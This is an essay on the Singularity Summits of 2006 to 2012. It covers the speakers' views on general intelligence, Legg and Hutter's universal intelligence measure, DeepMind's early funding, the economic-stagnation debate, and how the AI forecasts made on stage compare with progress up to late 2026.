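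Goertzel's position was between theirs. According to The New Atlantis, he listed the possible routes to AGI at the 2009 summit and said he was taking an "integrative approach" that combined them. His design gave several learning methods a shared memory, so that one could help when another got stuck. He was also the most impatient of the four. In 2006 he had given a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", and in 2009 he said that seven years were left if people really tried.

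### Why the answer affects the speed of self-improvement

Suppose AI research takes twenty skills, each accounting for 5% of the working time. If one general ability underlies them all, doubling that ability would double the speed of the research. If the skills are separate, doubling the speed of one saves only 2.5% of the time, and even making it instant would speed up the research by only about 5%. Doubling the pace of the research would then require making ten of the skills instant or doubling the speed of all twenty, so Yudkowsky's chain reaction would probably die out.

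Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson had argued over this at length on a shared blog in 2008. Hanson thought that a mind's power came mostly from a large stock of specific knowledge and methods. He expected many firms to build up and trade these, so no single machine would race ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky expected a small number of insights into the mind's basic design to matter more.

Tooby's position also allows machines to improve quickly. He wrote that the essential work was "discovering sets of principles that solve a particular family of problem". A machine that became good at this could produce many specialists, including some that were better at discovering principles. That would satisfy Chalmers's version of Good's argument, which needs only one ability that helps to build better versions of itself and improves other abilities as it grows.

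Tooby's forecast has not held up, because today's language models are single networks that learned from text in every field by one general method. Their abilities are still uneven. They have improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and the skills that improve more slowly hold back any speed-up in research.

### Legg's formula

Legg gave a talk of his own, "Universal measures of intelligence", based on work with Marcus Hutter, who had supervised his doctorate. Legg and Hutter (2005), in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, had boiled down many existing definitions to one: an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Two years later, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, developed the mathematics in full:

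Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

The agent π is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game. E contains every such environment that a computer program could produce and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.

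K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on an agreed reference computer. Every extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count most. The measure therefore favors an agent that follows Occam's razor, preferring the simplest explanation that fits, because it will do well in those environments. The total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

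A toy version needs only two environments, both slot machines with two levers. Each game lasts 100 pulls, with a reward of 0.01 for every winning pull. In the first game the left lever always wins. In the second the winning lever alternates, starting on the left. One agent always pulls left, another alternates, and a third experiments until it spots the pattern, losing 3 pulls in the first game and 10 in the second. If the shortest program for the first game is 3 bits long and the shortest for the second is 6, the games have weights of 1/8 and 1/64, and the always-left agent scores 1 × 1/8 + 0.5 × 1/64, or 0.133.

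| Agent | Reward, left always wins | Reward, winner alternates | Score with program lengths 3 and 6 | Score with program lengths 6 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pulls left | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.133 | 0.078 |
| Always alternates | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.078 | 0.133 |
| Learns the pattern | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.135 | 0.128 |

The learner scores slightly higher than the others in the fourth column. With more games in the set, such as one in which the right lever always wins, it would score far higher than the two agents that can't adapt.

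### A test, and the objections

At the summit Legg described an "Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient", a test that estimates Υ for real programs. The fullest account comes from an audience member's blog, Bayesian Investor's *quantifying artificial intelligence* (2010), which called Legg's talk the most interesting of the summit. Legg had run the test on more than a thousand environments. He tried it on Monte-Carlo AIXI, a cut-down version of Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI. AIXI gets the highest possible score but would need unlimited computing power. When a person tried a small part of the test, the difficulty ranged from easy to incomprehensible.

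Legg said that much of the work had been done the week before. The blogger's main complaint was that Legg didn't specify the set of environments, which Legg said would take a fifty-page paper. Without a specification, nobody could tell whether the environments resembled the real world or simply suited Monte-Carlo AIXI. Legg replied in effect that different subsets gave roughly similar results.

Shane Legg and Joel Veness published the details in 2011. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity, K, in general, so they generated random programs for a very simple computer and used them as environments. If coin flips supply the bits, a particular 6-bit program comes up an eighth as often as a particular 3-bit one, which gives short programs the extra weight the formula requires. The agents they tested ranked in the order experts would have expected, with Monte-Carlo AIXI first.

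A more serious difficulty is that the measure depends on the choice of reference computer. The last column of the table swaps the two program lengths, as if the agreed computer had a built-in instruction for alternating, and the agent that blindly alternates now beats the learner. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that the measure is biased unless someone restricts which computers are allowed. He also proved a "No Free Lunch" result for a finite version. In results of this type, every agent does equally well on average if all environments count equally, so an agent's advantage depends on the weights. In 2015 Hutter himself, with Jan Leike, proved that a perverse choice of computer can make AIXI score close to the minimum.

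Hernández Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, objected that the formula ignores time, so an agent that takes a century over each move can score as well as a quick one. They proposed an "anytime" test, which adjusts its difficulty to the agent and can be stopped at any point, giving a better estimate the longer it runs. That March, Goertzel had published his own variation, which gives more weight to the environments and goals that matter to the system in practice and penalises an agent for using more computing power.

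The formula also treats the agent as separate from its environment. The environment doesn't include the computer that runs the agent, so the agent can't redesign that computer and nobody can switch it off. An agent's score therefore can't show how well it would improve itself, which is what the Institute most wanted to know.

The formula also does not settle the dispute with Tooby, because a network of specialists could score as highly as one general method. Tooby claimed that there can be no master algorithm. In principle AIXI is one, since its one-line definition covers every computable environment. But Tooby's argument was that brains and computers are small compared with the universe, and AIXI ignores that limit. The practical dispute was about how general a machine with limited computing resources can be.

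Bayesian Investor saw two uses for the test. Plotting the best program's score each year would help people forecast when machines would overtake them. He worried about the second use, which was to breed programs and keep whichever scored highest. He thought that with enough computing power this would probably produce a superhuman intelligence, almost certainly an unfriendly one, but he correctly believed that no one had enough yet. Chalmers had favoured roughly the same breeding method the year before, but inside a sealed world.

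### Hassabis's talk

Demis Hassabis, Legg's future business partner, spoke on 14 August, the day Sejnowski and Bray debated whether a living system can be simulated. He was a 34-year-old Londoner, a former chess prodigy and video-game designer who had taken a doctorate in neuroscience to find out how the brain handles knowledge. Hal Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google*, an article for The Economist's magazine 1843, that Hassabis described two failed approaches to AGI. One was to write down all the rules of thought by hand, but he considered the mind too subtle for that. The other was to copy the brain's physical network, which he compared to studying a computer's transistors to find out how Excel works.

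He wanted to copy the brain's methods but not its wiring. Two days earlier, in The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), he had said that AGI through brain emulation was at least fifty years off. A silicon machine might have to run the brain's algorithms quite differently. He thought the main gap was between perception and concepts, since no learning program could get from images to an idea such as what a city is or how heavy something is.

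This was close to what Kurzweil called reverse-engineering, and Horgan's objection applies, because nobody knew most of the brain's methods either. Hassabis gave at least one example of a known method, telling the audience that the brain replays experiences during sleep and draws general lessons from them, and that AI should do the same.

DeepMind's first famous program did something similar. In 2013 it learned to play Atari games from the picture on the screen and the score, by storing past moments of play and training on random samples of them. The technique helped a great deal, but the AI researcher Long-Ji Lin had published it in 1992, so neuroscience mostly provided a reason to take an old idea seriously. Language models later closed much of the gap between perception and concepts with even less help from neuroscience. Hassabis was right that nobody needed to copy the brain's wiring,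 but he overestimated how much engineers would learn from its algorithms.

### How DeepMind got its first money

Hassabis's opening slide had a blue swirl in the corner with the word "DeepMind" under it. Hodson writes that this was the company's first public appearance, three months before its official founding on 15 November 2010. By his account, the lecture was a pretext for Hassabis, who had spent a year trying to get invited to the summit because he wanted one minute with Thiel.

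The New York Times later reported the story, based partly on Hassabis's account, and Business Insider repeated it. At a party at Thiel's home, Hassabis remarked that the best chess players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value. He knew that Thiel loved chess and said he had been "preparing for that meeting for a year". Thiel agreed to meet Hassabis and his cofounders, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the next day.

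According to Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Legg brought Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced Legg and Hassabis to Thiel.

These accounts mostly fit together if the party took place during the summit, but they disagree about how hard it was to get an invitation. Hodson says Hassabis struggled to get one, while Mallaby says Legg already knew the organisers. Mallaby's version is more likely, since Legg's thesis had won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch. Hassabis refused to speak to Hodson, who relied on 25 mostly anonymous sources, but he talked to the Times and to Mallaby. The year spent seeking an invitation may also be the year spent preparing for the meeting.

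Hodson says that DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. The Times gives Thiel's share as about $2.25 million, which matches Hodson's figure at that autumn's exchange rate of about $1.60 to the pound. A forum post called *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* gave the impression that Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype who spoke at the next two summits, had invested from the start. Tallinn explained in the comments that his fund joined in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1%.

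Thiel had his own reasons to say yes. At the 2009 summit he had said he was less afraid of a robot uprising than of the Singularity taking too long. According to *Book review*, another review of Mallaby's biography, on the forum LessWrong, he was also comfortable with DeepMind because hardly anybody else would have backed it. By late 2012 he found it too expensive and too mainstream, which the reviewer calls bizarre for that date. Blockworks, also drawing on Mallaby, reports that Thiel's Founders Fund backed out of a promised $10 million when a $65 million round was nearly complete, and that DeepMind nearly missed payroll. Hassabis found a replacement at the last moment, but he was tired of fundraising. Google bought the company for $600 million in January 2014. Hodson puts the early investors' return at 5,000%, which would have turned Thiel's stake into about $115 million.

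So Yudkowsky, whose institute wanted safety solved before anyone built AGI, helped finance a company set up to build it. Hassabis shared some of his fears. The LessWrong review quotes Mallaby's judgement that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but agreed that a single careful project offered the best chance of safe AI. According to one of Hodson's sources, Google signed an agreement as part of the sale that gave an ethics board control of any future AGI. Millicosm calls the plan a complete failure, since the board no longer exists and Google has absorbed DeepMind.

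### Hassabis and Legg in 2026

Hassabis shortened his forecast repeatedly during 2026. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years. In May, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported his view that it could arrive in four years or sooner and that society had only a few years to prepare. He also said that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) reported that he stepped down as chief executive on 5 August, after model delays and several prominent departures. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet. ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026) quotes him as saying that AGI was "close at hand".

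In October Demis Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal that he expected artificial general intelligence within two to three years. He means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes his "Einstein Test", which a machine would pass if it could work out general relativity knowing only the physics of 1911.

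His remarks on the dangers are harder to reconcile. In June, according to a transcript published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading companies and asked for "smart regulation" quick enough to keep up with them. In October, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he said that hurried laws on a technology nobody yet understands would almost certainly be wrong, and that wrong regulation is worse than none. Each statement is reasonable on its own, but if AGI is two or three years away, governments that wait until they understand it may well pass their laws after it has arrived.

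In a written interview in 2011, Legg gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2028. In 2025 he still gave even odds by that year for what he calls minimal AGI, an agent that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. Hassabis's October forecast points to late 2028 or 2029, close to Legg's date, but for a system with Einstein's abilities rather than an ordinary person's.

In the 2011 interview Legg also ranked AI as the greatest risk to humanity this century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease. He put the chance that human-level AI would wipe people out at maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. In 2023 he and Hassabis both signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

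## 2011 and 2012: is progress slowing, and can anyone forecast AI?

Legg's forecast of 2028 assumed that research would keep advancing. At the New York summit in October 2011, two speakers argued that progress outside computing had nearly stopped decades earlier. The economist Tyler Cowen gave a talk on his book *The Great Stagnation* and debated its thesis with Vassar. Thiel gave a talk called "Back to the future".

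### Cowen's great stagnation

Interfluidity's *On Tyler Cowen's "Great Stagnation"* summarizes Cowen's thesis that the income of the median American household has grown much more slowly since 1973 than people had come to expect. Cowen blamed slower technological change and the exhaustion of "low-hanging fruit", gains that a country can make only once, such as sending nearly everyone to secondary school. According to ITIF's *Debate on "The Great Stagnation"* (2011), an event notice from a Washington think tank, he thought the internet was dazzling but had added little to growth, employment or productivity.

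He gave figures for this a month after the summit, at the Techonomy conference in Arizona. Worth's *Tyler Cowen Doesn't Believe Tech Is Central Economic Driving Force* quotes him as saying that median income had not risen since 1997 and was up only about 25% since 1973, and that the country had added no net jobs in a decade. He concluded from productivity statistics that Americans were producing new ideas at about a sixth of the rate of the 1920s and 1930s. By comparison, American family income roughly doubled between 1947 and 1973, and at that pace it would have reached 2.75 times its 1973 level by 2011.

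Vassar's answer is harder to establish. MIRI's page lists the debate without audio or a transcript, and the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* offers only a video. Technoverse Blog's *What You Missed at Singularity Summit 2011* (2011), written by an attendee, reports Cowen's views but none of Vassar's. By that account, Cowen thought America was heading for stagnation because its society was too "egalitarian" and soft, and he recommended nineteenth-century Germany as a model, which the blogger mocked ("That ended well, of course"). Cowen also gave a talk that weekend, so he may have said this there and not in the debate.

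Erik Brynjolfsson, an MIT economist, gave a fuller reply to the same evidence in a debate with Cowen in Arizona. Econlife's *Is the problem stagnation or education?* (2011) reports that Cowen said cars, antibiotics and refrigerators had transformed his grandmother's life, and that relatively little had changed since. Brynjolfsson countered with his brother's heart transplant and the digital technology that was changing workplaces. He thought technology was leaving many people behind, including less-skilled workers.

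Flat median income fits both men's explanations. If five households earn $20,000, $40,000, $50,000, $80,000 and $100,000, and the richest household's income triples, total income rises by 69% but the median is still $50,000. Output per hour is better evidence for Cowen because it is an average over the whole economy, like the GDP figures Norvig had used in 2007. But it only partly supports him, because it grew about twice as fast in the decade after 1995 as in the two decades before, largely thanks to computers, and then slowed again.

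### Thiel on a society that hides its technology

Thiel agreed that progress had slowed, and he blamed people's attitudes. In Aspen that August, he had called technology as a whole "stalled out" despite "insane progress" in computers and the internet (McCullagh, 2011, *Peter Thiel thinks tech innovation has 'stalled'*). At the summit, he told the audience that society had turned against technology and was uncomfortable imagining the far future (The Street, 2011, *Society Turned Against Tech, Thiel Says*). When someone asked how that fitted with the popularity of Apple's products, Thiel said they proved his point, because Apple designs them to work as if by magic and hides the technology underneath.

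But a refrigerator hides its compressor just as well, and Cowen's grandmother could welcome hers without distrusting engineers.

Thiel had made a better argument at the 2009 summit. The New Atlantis reports that he called the financial crisis a technology crisis, because all credit is a claim on the future. On this view, people had borrowed against growth that never came. He also said that real wages had been flat since 1973 while Americans worked many more hours. That is compatible with Cowen's 25%, because a household that works longer at the same hourly wage earns more.

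### What a slowdown would change

A general slowdown would push back Kurzweil's dates. In 2011, his date for human-level AI, 2029, was eighteen years away. If everything he relied on had moved at half the speed he assumed, that date would have slipped to 2047. But Thiel explicitly exempted computers, and Cowen's complaint about the internet was about its small effect on the economy rather than whether machines were improving. Their evidence counts mostly against Kurzweil's hopes for medicine and nanotechnology, which he needed for merging people with machines.

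The case that superintelligent machines are dangerous does not depend on when they arrive. Bostrom's 2006 argument relied on the size of the loss, which is much the same in 2047 as in 2029, and Omohundro's on what a goal-seeking machine would do whenever somebody built one. A delay reduces the danger only if people use the time to make machines safer. But a delay does weaken the case for working on the problem immediately, as Thorstad argues.

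AI progress has since sped up, but economic growth has not. By 2021 Cowen was on an online panel whose members broadly agreed that the stagnation was ending, according to Reason's *Is the Great Stagnation Over?* (2021). He still doesn't expect a boom. In Sana Labs' interview *Tyler Cowen*, he estimated that AI would raise American growth from about 2% a year to 2.5%, which would make the economy about 10% larger after twenty years than it would otherwise have been. He thinks government, nonprofits, higher education and the worst parts of health care are too inefficient to adopt AI quickly. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a similarly modest forecast in 2024. American productivity growth in 2026 is close to its long-run average, which is consistent with his view so far.

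### Mitchell's barrier of meaning

At the last summit, in San Francisco in October 2012, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and a former doctoral student of Hofstadter's, gave a talk called "AI and the Barrier of Meaning". The phrase "barrier of meaning" comes from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wrote in 1986, "I wonder whether or when artificial intelligence will ever crash the barrier of meaning." Mitchell set out the argument most fully in later essays. In *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, Mitchell (2020) explains that people understand the situations they meet, while even the most advanced AI systems lack a humanlike grasp of the concepts people try to teach them.

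Copycat, the program Mitchell developed with Hofstadter for her doctorate, shows what she means by a concept. It solved puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does iijjkk change to?" A program that has learned to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet answers iijjkl. Most people prefer iijjll, because they treat each pair as a single letter. Slides for one of her later talks include photographs of dog walking, one of which apparently shows someone walking a dog from a car. In the same slides, she calls forming concepts and using them fluidly "the most important open problem in AI" and suggests that machines may need bodies to do this.

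Mitchell used the argument against forecasters in a 2018 New York Times essay, *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*. Mind Matters' *Machines just don't do meaning* (2018) quotes the two forecasts she chose. Mark Zuckerberg wanted Facebook's AI to surpass people in vision, hearing, language and general cognition within five to ten years, and Legg had predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Mitchell had watched similar predictions fail for decades and was certain that these would fail too. She was right about Legg's date, since he now gives even his minimal AGI only a 50% chance by 2028. But a reader who took her argument seriously in 2018 would hardly have expected machines without bodies to be proving new theorems by 2026.

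Mitchell has since tested whether language models have the understanding she thinks they lack. In 2024 she and Martha Lewis gave them letter puzzles like Copycat's, but with the alphabet in a scrambled order. People adapted to the new order, but the models did much worse. Other researchers replied that the models mainly had trouble counting along an unfamiliar alphabet, and that a model allowed to run code could solve the puzzles. In 2025 Mitchell and several colleagues reported that the best models matched people's accuracy on puzzles with coloured grids when given the grids as text, but often used a superficial rule and missed the idea behind the puzzle.

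As of 2025, Mitchell still held that a correct answer doesn't prove understanding. The difference matters when a machine has relied on a shortcut that fails in a new situation. It matters less to a forecaster, because a machine that proves a theorem by a method unlike a human's has still proved it. Mitchell also rejects the case for catastrophic risk, and in a 2023 public debate in Toronto she argued against Tegmark and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that AI does not pose an existential threat.

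### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 forecasts

Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought there were good reasons to expect that nobody's dates for AI deserved trust, according to the transcript of his 2012 summit talk (Armstrong 2012, *How We're Predicting AI*). Experts judge best when they can break a problem into parts and, above all, when they find out whether they were right. AGI forecasters get no such feedback, because nobody has built AGI.

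He distinguished grind from insight. Grind is work that will be finished if enough people keep at it, such as making the next Michael Bay film, and earlier films show roughly how long that takes. As an example of insight, he asked whether anyone could guess when somebody would solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He complained that many forecasts of AGI treat insight as grind. These forecasts estimate when computers will match the brain in a measure such as operations per second, but skip the hard part of getting from a fast computer to a thinking one.

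The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026 with the help of AI. Nobody in 2012 could have predicted that date, which supports Armstrong. But if machines can search for insights, the supply of insights depends partly on computing power, and his two categories become harder to tell apart.

Armstrong's data came from *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), a study he had written with Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature for the Institute and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. He didn't adjust dates for partial or superintelligent AI, because there were about as many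 of one as of the other. He had to make judgement calls about phrases like "within thirty years", which can mean a range or a deadline, and he published the data so that others could make their own.

The predicted dates varied widely. Gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common, and seven forecasts fell after 2100. The most common prediction was that AI was 16 to 25 years away, which appeared in 21 of the 62 forecasts labelled expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert (39%). The fifteen forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A date about twenty years off is convenient because it is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant but too far away to embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, but only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could check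 were within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, pointed out that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each forecaster reached a date, and they accepted the correction. AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation and found that people working on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did.

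The cluster at 16 to 25 years doesn't depend on that column, since it contains 34 of all 95 forecasts. But the cluster doesn't show that recent forecasts were wrong. People who always predict AI in twenty years will be wrong for decades, then right about twenty years before it arrives. Counted from the 2012 summit, 16 to 25 years gives 2028 to 2037, which includes both Legg's date and Kurzweil's. The most popular answer, which the audience laughed at, may have been a good one by then.

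Published forecasts also come from an unusual group of people. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of forecasting, notes that people seldom write books predicting that nothing exciting will happen for a while. In its rough comparison, surveys gave dates up to 23 years later than public statements by similar people.

Armstrong advised widening the error bars in both directions. His own 80% range for AGI was 5 to 100 years. He considered whole brain emulation the best subject for a forecast, because it breaks down into steps that mostly need steady work. But his colleague Sandberg's simulations gave arrival dates for it spread over the whole century, so Armstrong thought other forecasts should be at least as uncertain. He said a crucial insight might arrive "tomorrow". It may already have come, because weeks earlier a neural network had beaten older image-recognition methods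 by a wide margin, and the same line of research led to language models.

He had more confidence in some arguments about what AGI would be like. He reduced Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's arguments to the modest claim that many designs could behave dangerously in unexpected ways, and a demand that programmers show moderate sceptics that their design is safe. If they can't, he asked, "why are you going ahead?" The question applies whether the machine is due next year or in 2100. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later included Omohundro's paper and Kurzweil's predictions among its five case studies.

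### Scoring the dates given on stage

Any score depends on what counts as human-level AI. The systems of late 2026 hold conversations on nearly any subject, often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day, and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades or longer. They still can't replace a researcher. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (November 2026) estimated that its agents completed, unaided, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. The table counts human-level AI as not yet achieved.

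| Speaker and summit | Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2006 | Medicine adds a year to life expectancy every year | 2021 | Missed by a long way |
| Voss, 2007 | Human-level AI, "almost certainly" within ten years and quite likely within five | 2017 | Missed |
| Goertzel, 2007 | A positive Singularity within nine years, "if we really, really try" | 2016 | Missed, unless the condition excuses it |
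| Kurzweil, 2007 | A $1,000 laptop with enough power to simulate a brain | 2022 | Missed; such a laptop had roughly a twentieth of his lowest estimate |
| Modha, 2008 | A simulation of a whole human brain at full speed | 2018 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2006 and 2007 | Human-level AI before 2030 | 2029 | Open, and plausible |
| Armstrong, 2012 | AGI in 5 to 100 years, with 80% confidence | 2017 to 2112 | Open |

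Goertzel at least kept to the same date, with his forecasts from 2006, 2007 and 2009 all pointing to 2016. His forecast is hard to refute because it depends on people trying hard enough, and he can always say that nobody did.

Kurzweil's misses are mostly in medicine and hardware, while his forecast for AI has held up. Armstrong would have expected the opposite, because hardware is the standard example of grind. Kurzweil may therefore turn out to be right about the date without having had a reliable way of predicting it. He chose the Turing test as his measure, and a language model passed a five-minute version in 2025, when judges took it for the human 73% of the time. His long-standing bet on the test with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires two-hour interviews.

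The more cautious forecasts may prove no more accurate. Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009), a report on that year's summit, contrasted Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 with those of others who expected machines to surpass people in 40 to 100 years, or 2049 at the earliest. Hardly anyone at the leading AI companies now expects it to take that long.

### How forecasters have erred since

Forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive kept moving later for years after the summits. In 2016 Open Philanthropy noted, from a chart of past forecasts, that the median date seemed to have moved about a year later each year.

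More recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. AI experts expected progress to be too slow, but they did better than the public and the superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, who missed by the most. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they passed that in July, with $100 billion. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

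Todd's questions covered months and had checkable answers, so his results are little direct evidence about when AGI will arrive. They show that some experts can now forecast AI better than the public, at least over short periods. AI researchers can also see their forecasts succeed or fail within a year, which is the feedback Armstrong thought they lacked. The superforecasters tend to start from how slowly things usually change, which probably hurt them here.

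The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, moved the group's forecasts much earlier. Previously, even its most bullish forecaster saw only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Now all the update's forecasters think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress a great deal. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. A forecast that moves this far in one revision had error bars that were too narrow, and the new one could be too early, as Voss's was. But it can be checked in about a year, unlike nearly all the forecasts in Armstrong's collection.

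## Who came, how they reacted and how the press reported it

The first summit, held in 2006 at Stanford's Memorial Auditorium, was free and drew the largest recorded crowd of the series. A blogger quoted by Fight Aging! reported more than 1,800 filled seats and a waiting list of 1,000. The auditorium holds about 1,700 people, so the seat count is probably a little high.

### Attendance and prices

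The Institute charged $50 for the two-day 2007 summit, including two lunches and a reception. Emerson wrote in the announcement that such an event would normally cost hundreds, and that the organisers had kept the price low to attract a large audience. In *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, published in the San Francisco Chronicle the day before the summit, Abate (2007) expected more than 700 scientists and technology leaders. Bailey, who was there, estimated about 600, and the Associated Press (AP) reported only "hundreds". The theatre's capacity of just under a thousand limited attendance.

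Two years later, a weekend ticket in New York cost $498, according to Courtney Boyd Myers's Forbes report, *Machine Intelligence* (Myers, 2009). Myers put the attendance at more than 800, and Bailey at about 900. Eight hundred full-price tickets would have brought in about $400,000, compared with some $30,000 in 2007, but the real total was presumably lower, since speakers and reporters rarely pay. *The Singularity Summit Was Near; It Has Now Come and Gone* (Koski, 2009) describes a "friend" of the Institute asking the audience for money towards the end.

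Attendance figures for the last two summits are vaguer. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine and a speaker in 2011, wrote in Scientific American (*In the Year 9595*) that hundreds of people attended. Hamdan Azhar, a data scientist who went in 2012, estimated in Mic (*Human Immortality*) that several hundred people were there.

Azhar describes most attendees as white men between 20 and 40 with some technical background, alongside a smaller group of bloggers, journalists and life coaches. A reporter quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Circa 2012* saw engineers from Google and IBM, hedge fund analysts and Defense Department contractors in the hall that weekend. In 2009 two hedge fund managers told Myers that they had flown from London because the Singularity was vital to their long-term investments. Flavorwire's *Man vs. Machine* (2009) gives more attention to the attendees' rainbow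 socks and cowboy boots.

### What the audiences applauded

The audience at the free 2006 summit was wary. One observer quoted by Fight Aging! wrote that the loudest applause went to the speakers with "the most reactionary views", and found this strange at an event about technological change in Silicon Valley. Dick Lepre wrote on Daily Kos that he was "stunned" by the fears of both the speakers and the audience. Both men were enthusiasts, and "reactionary" was their word for anyone who was worried, but they agree about the mood. A free event at a university would naturally attract people who had not made up their minds.

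The mood in 2007 was more studious. Corwin found the summit academic in flavour and the audience "smart, civilized, and serious".

By 2009, when tickets cost ten times as much, Kurzweil was the star. Accounts of his welcome differ. Myers heard wild applause. Ari Schulman, who covered the weekend for The New Atlantis, heard great applause but saw an attempted standing ovation fail. The reporter for Popular Science had to wait for a standing ovation to die down. Kurzweil spoke on both days, so they may have been describing different moments. But Koski remembered more than a hundred slides on the first day, while Schulman saw Kurzweil walk on that day with a pad of paper and say he wasn't giving a formal talk. Schulman's account is probably more reliable because he was writing as it happened.

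Schulman compared the scene to a king descending after the play to give his judgment. According to The New Atlantis, however, Thiel drew a longer queue of questioners than Kurzweil or anyone else before him. During a panel on the scientific method, the moderator, James Jorasch, asked whether scientists should drop their other work and devote themselves to AI. The physicist Michael Nielsen replied that most of them had no skills to contribute. Jorasch suggested retraining them, and the audience responded with what The New Atlantis (2009) called "rapturous applause".

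Schulman's retrospective, which a blogger reprinted in *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009), is the best account of what it was like to attend. Many people had known the movement only through the internet, and they were most excited during the breaks, when they could talk to one another and look for Kurzweil. Several told Schulman they were frustrated that they hadn't been able to ask questions. He thought the organisers had copied the format of a scientific conference for something that was really a movement, and suggested seminars instead. The blogger recommended something closer to a political rally or a revival meeting. Seminars would have produced more debate, because more than thirty talks and panels in two days left little time to press a speaker on a weak point.

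Many speakers were not committed to the Singularity movement. Nadrian Seeman, a chemist who built tiny machines out of DNA, told Koski on the way in that he had barely heard of the Singularity and wasn't sure why the organisers had invited him. In *Revenge of the nerds* (The Independent, 2010), Hassabis said he was not a "singularitarian", a label he found "a bit Californian". He also thought AI was so far from being dangerous that people should do much more work before trying to analyse the dangers. Max More rejected the label too, because he thought the Singularity relied on a single method of forecasting.

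The psychologist Steven Pinker spoke in 2012 about the historical decline of violence and never mentioned the Singularity, though in 2008 he had said there was "not the slightest reason to believe" in it. Kurzweil spoke next and presented Pinker's data as further evidence that health, wealth and happiness were growing exponentially and would continue to. At the party that evening, Azhar pointed out to Kurzweil that if the Singularity changes everything, nobody can know that today's trends will continue after it. Kurzweil paused, grinned and said that they would. In 2007, Yudkowsky had described the same conflict between schools of thought about the Singularity.

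### Thiel's vote and the panel on saving the world

Thiel began his talk on the second day of the 2009 summit by asking the audience which of seven scenarios worried them most. The only figures are Bailey's estimates in Reason, based on a show of hands.

| Scenario | Estimated share of the audience |
|---|---|
| Terrorists release a disease worse than smallpox and Ebola combined | 30% |
| The Singularity takes too long to happen | 30% |
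| Israel and Iran fight a thermonuclear war that spreads worldwide | 25% |
| A single totalitarian state rules the world | 10% |
| The Singularity happens and robots kill everyone | 5% |
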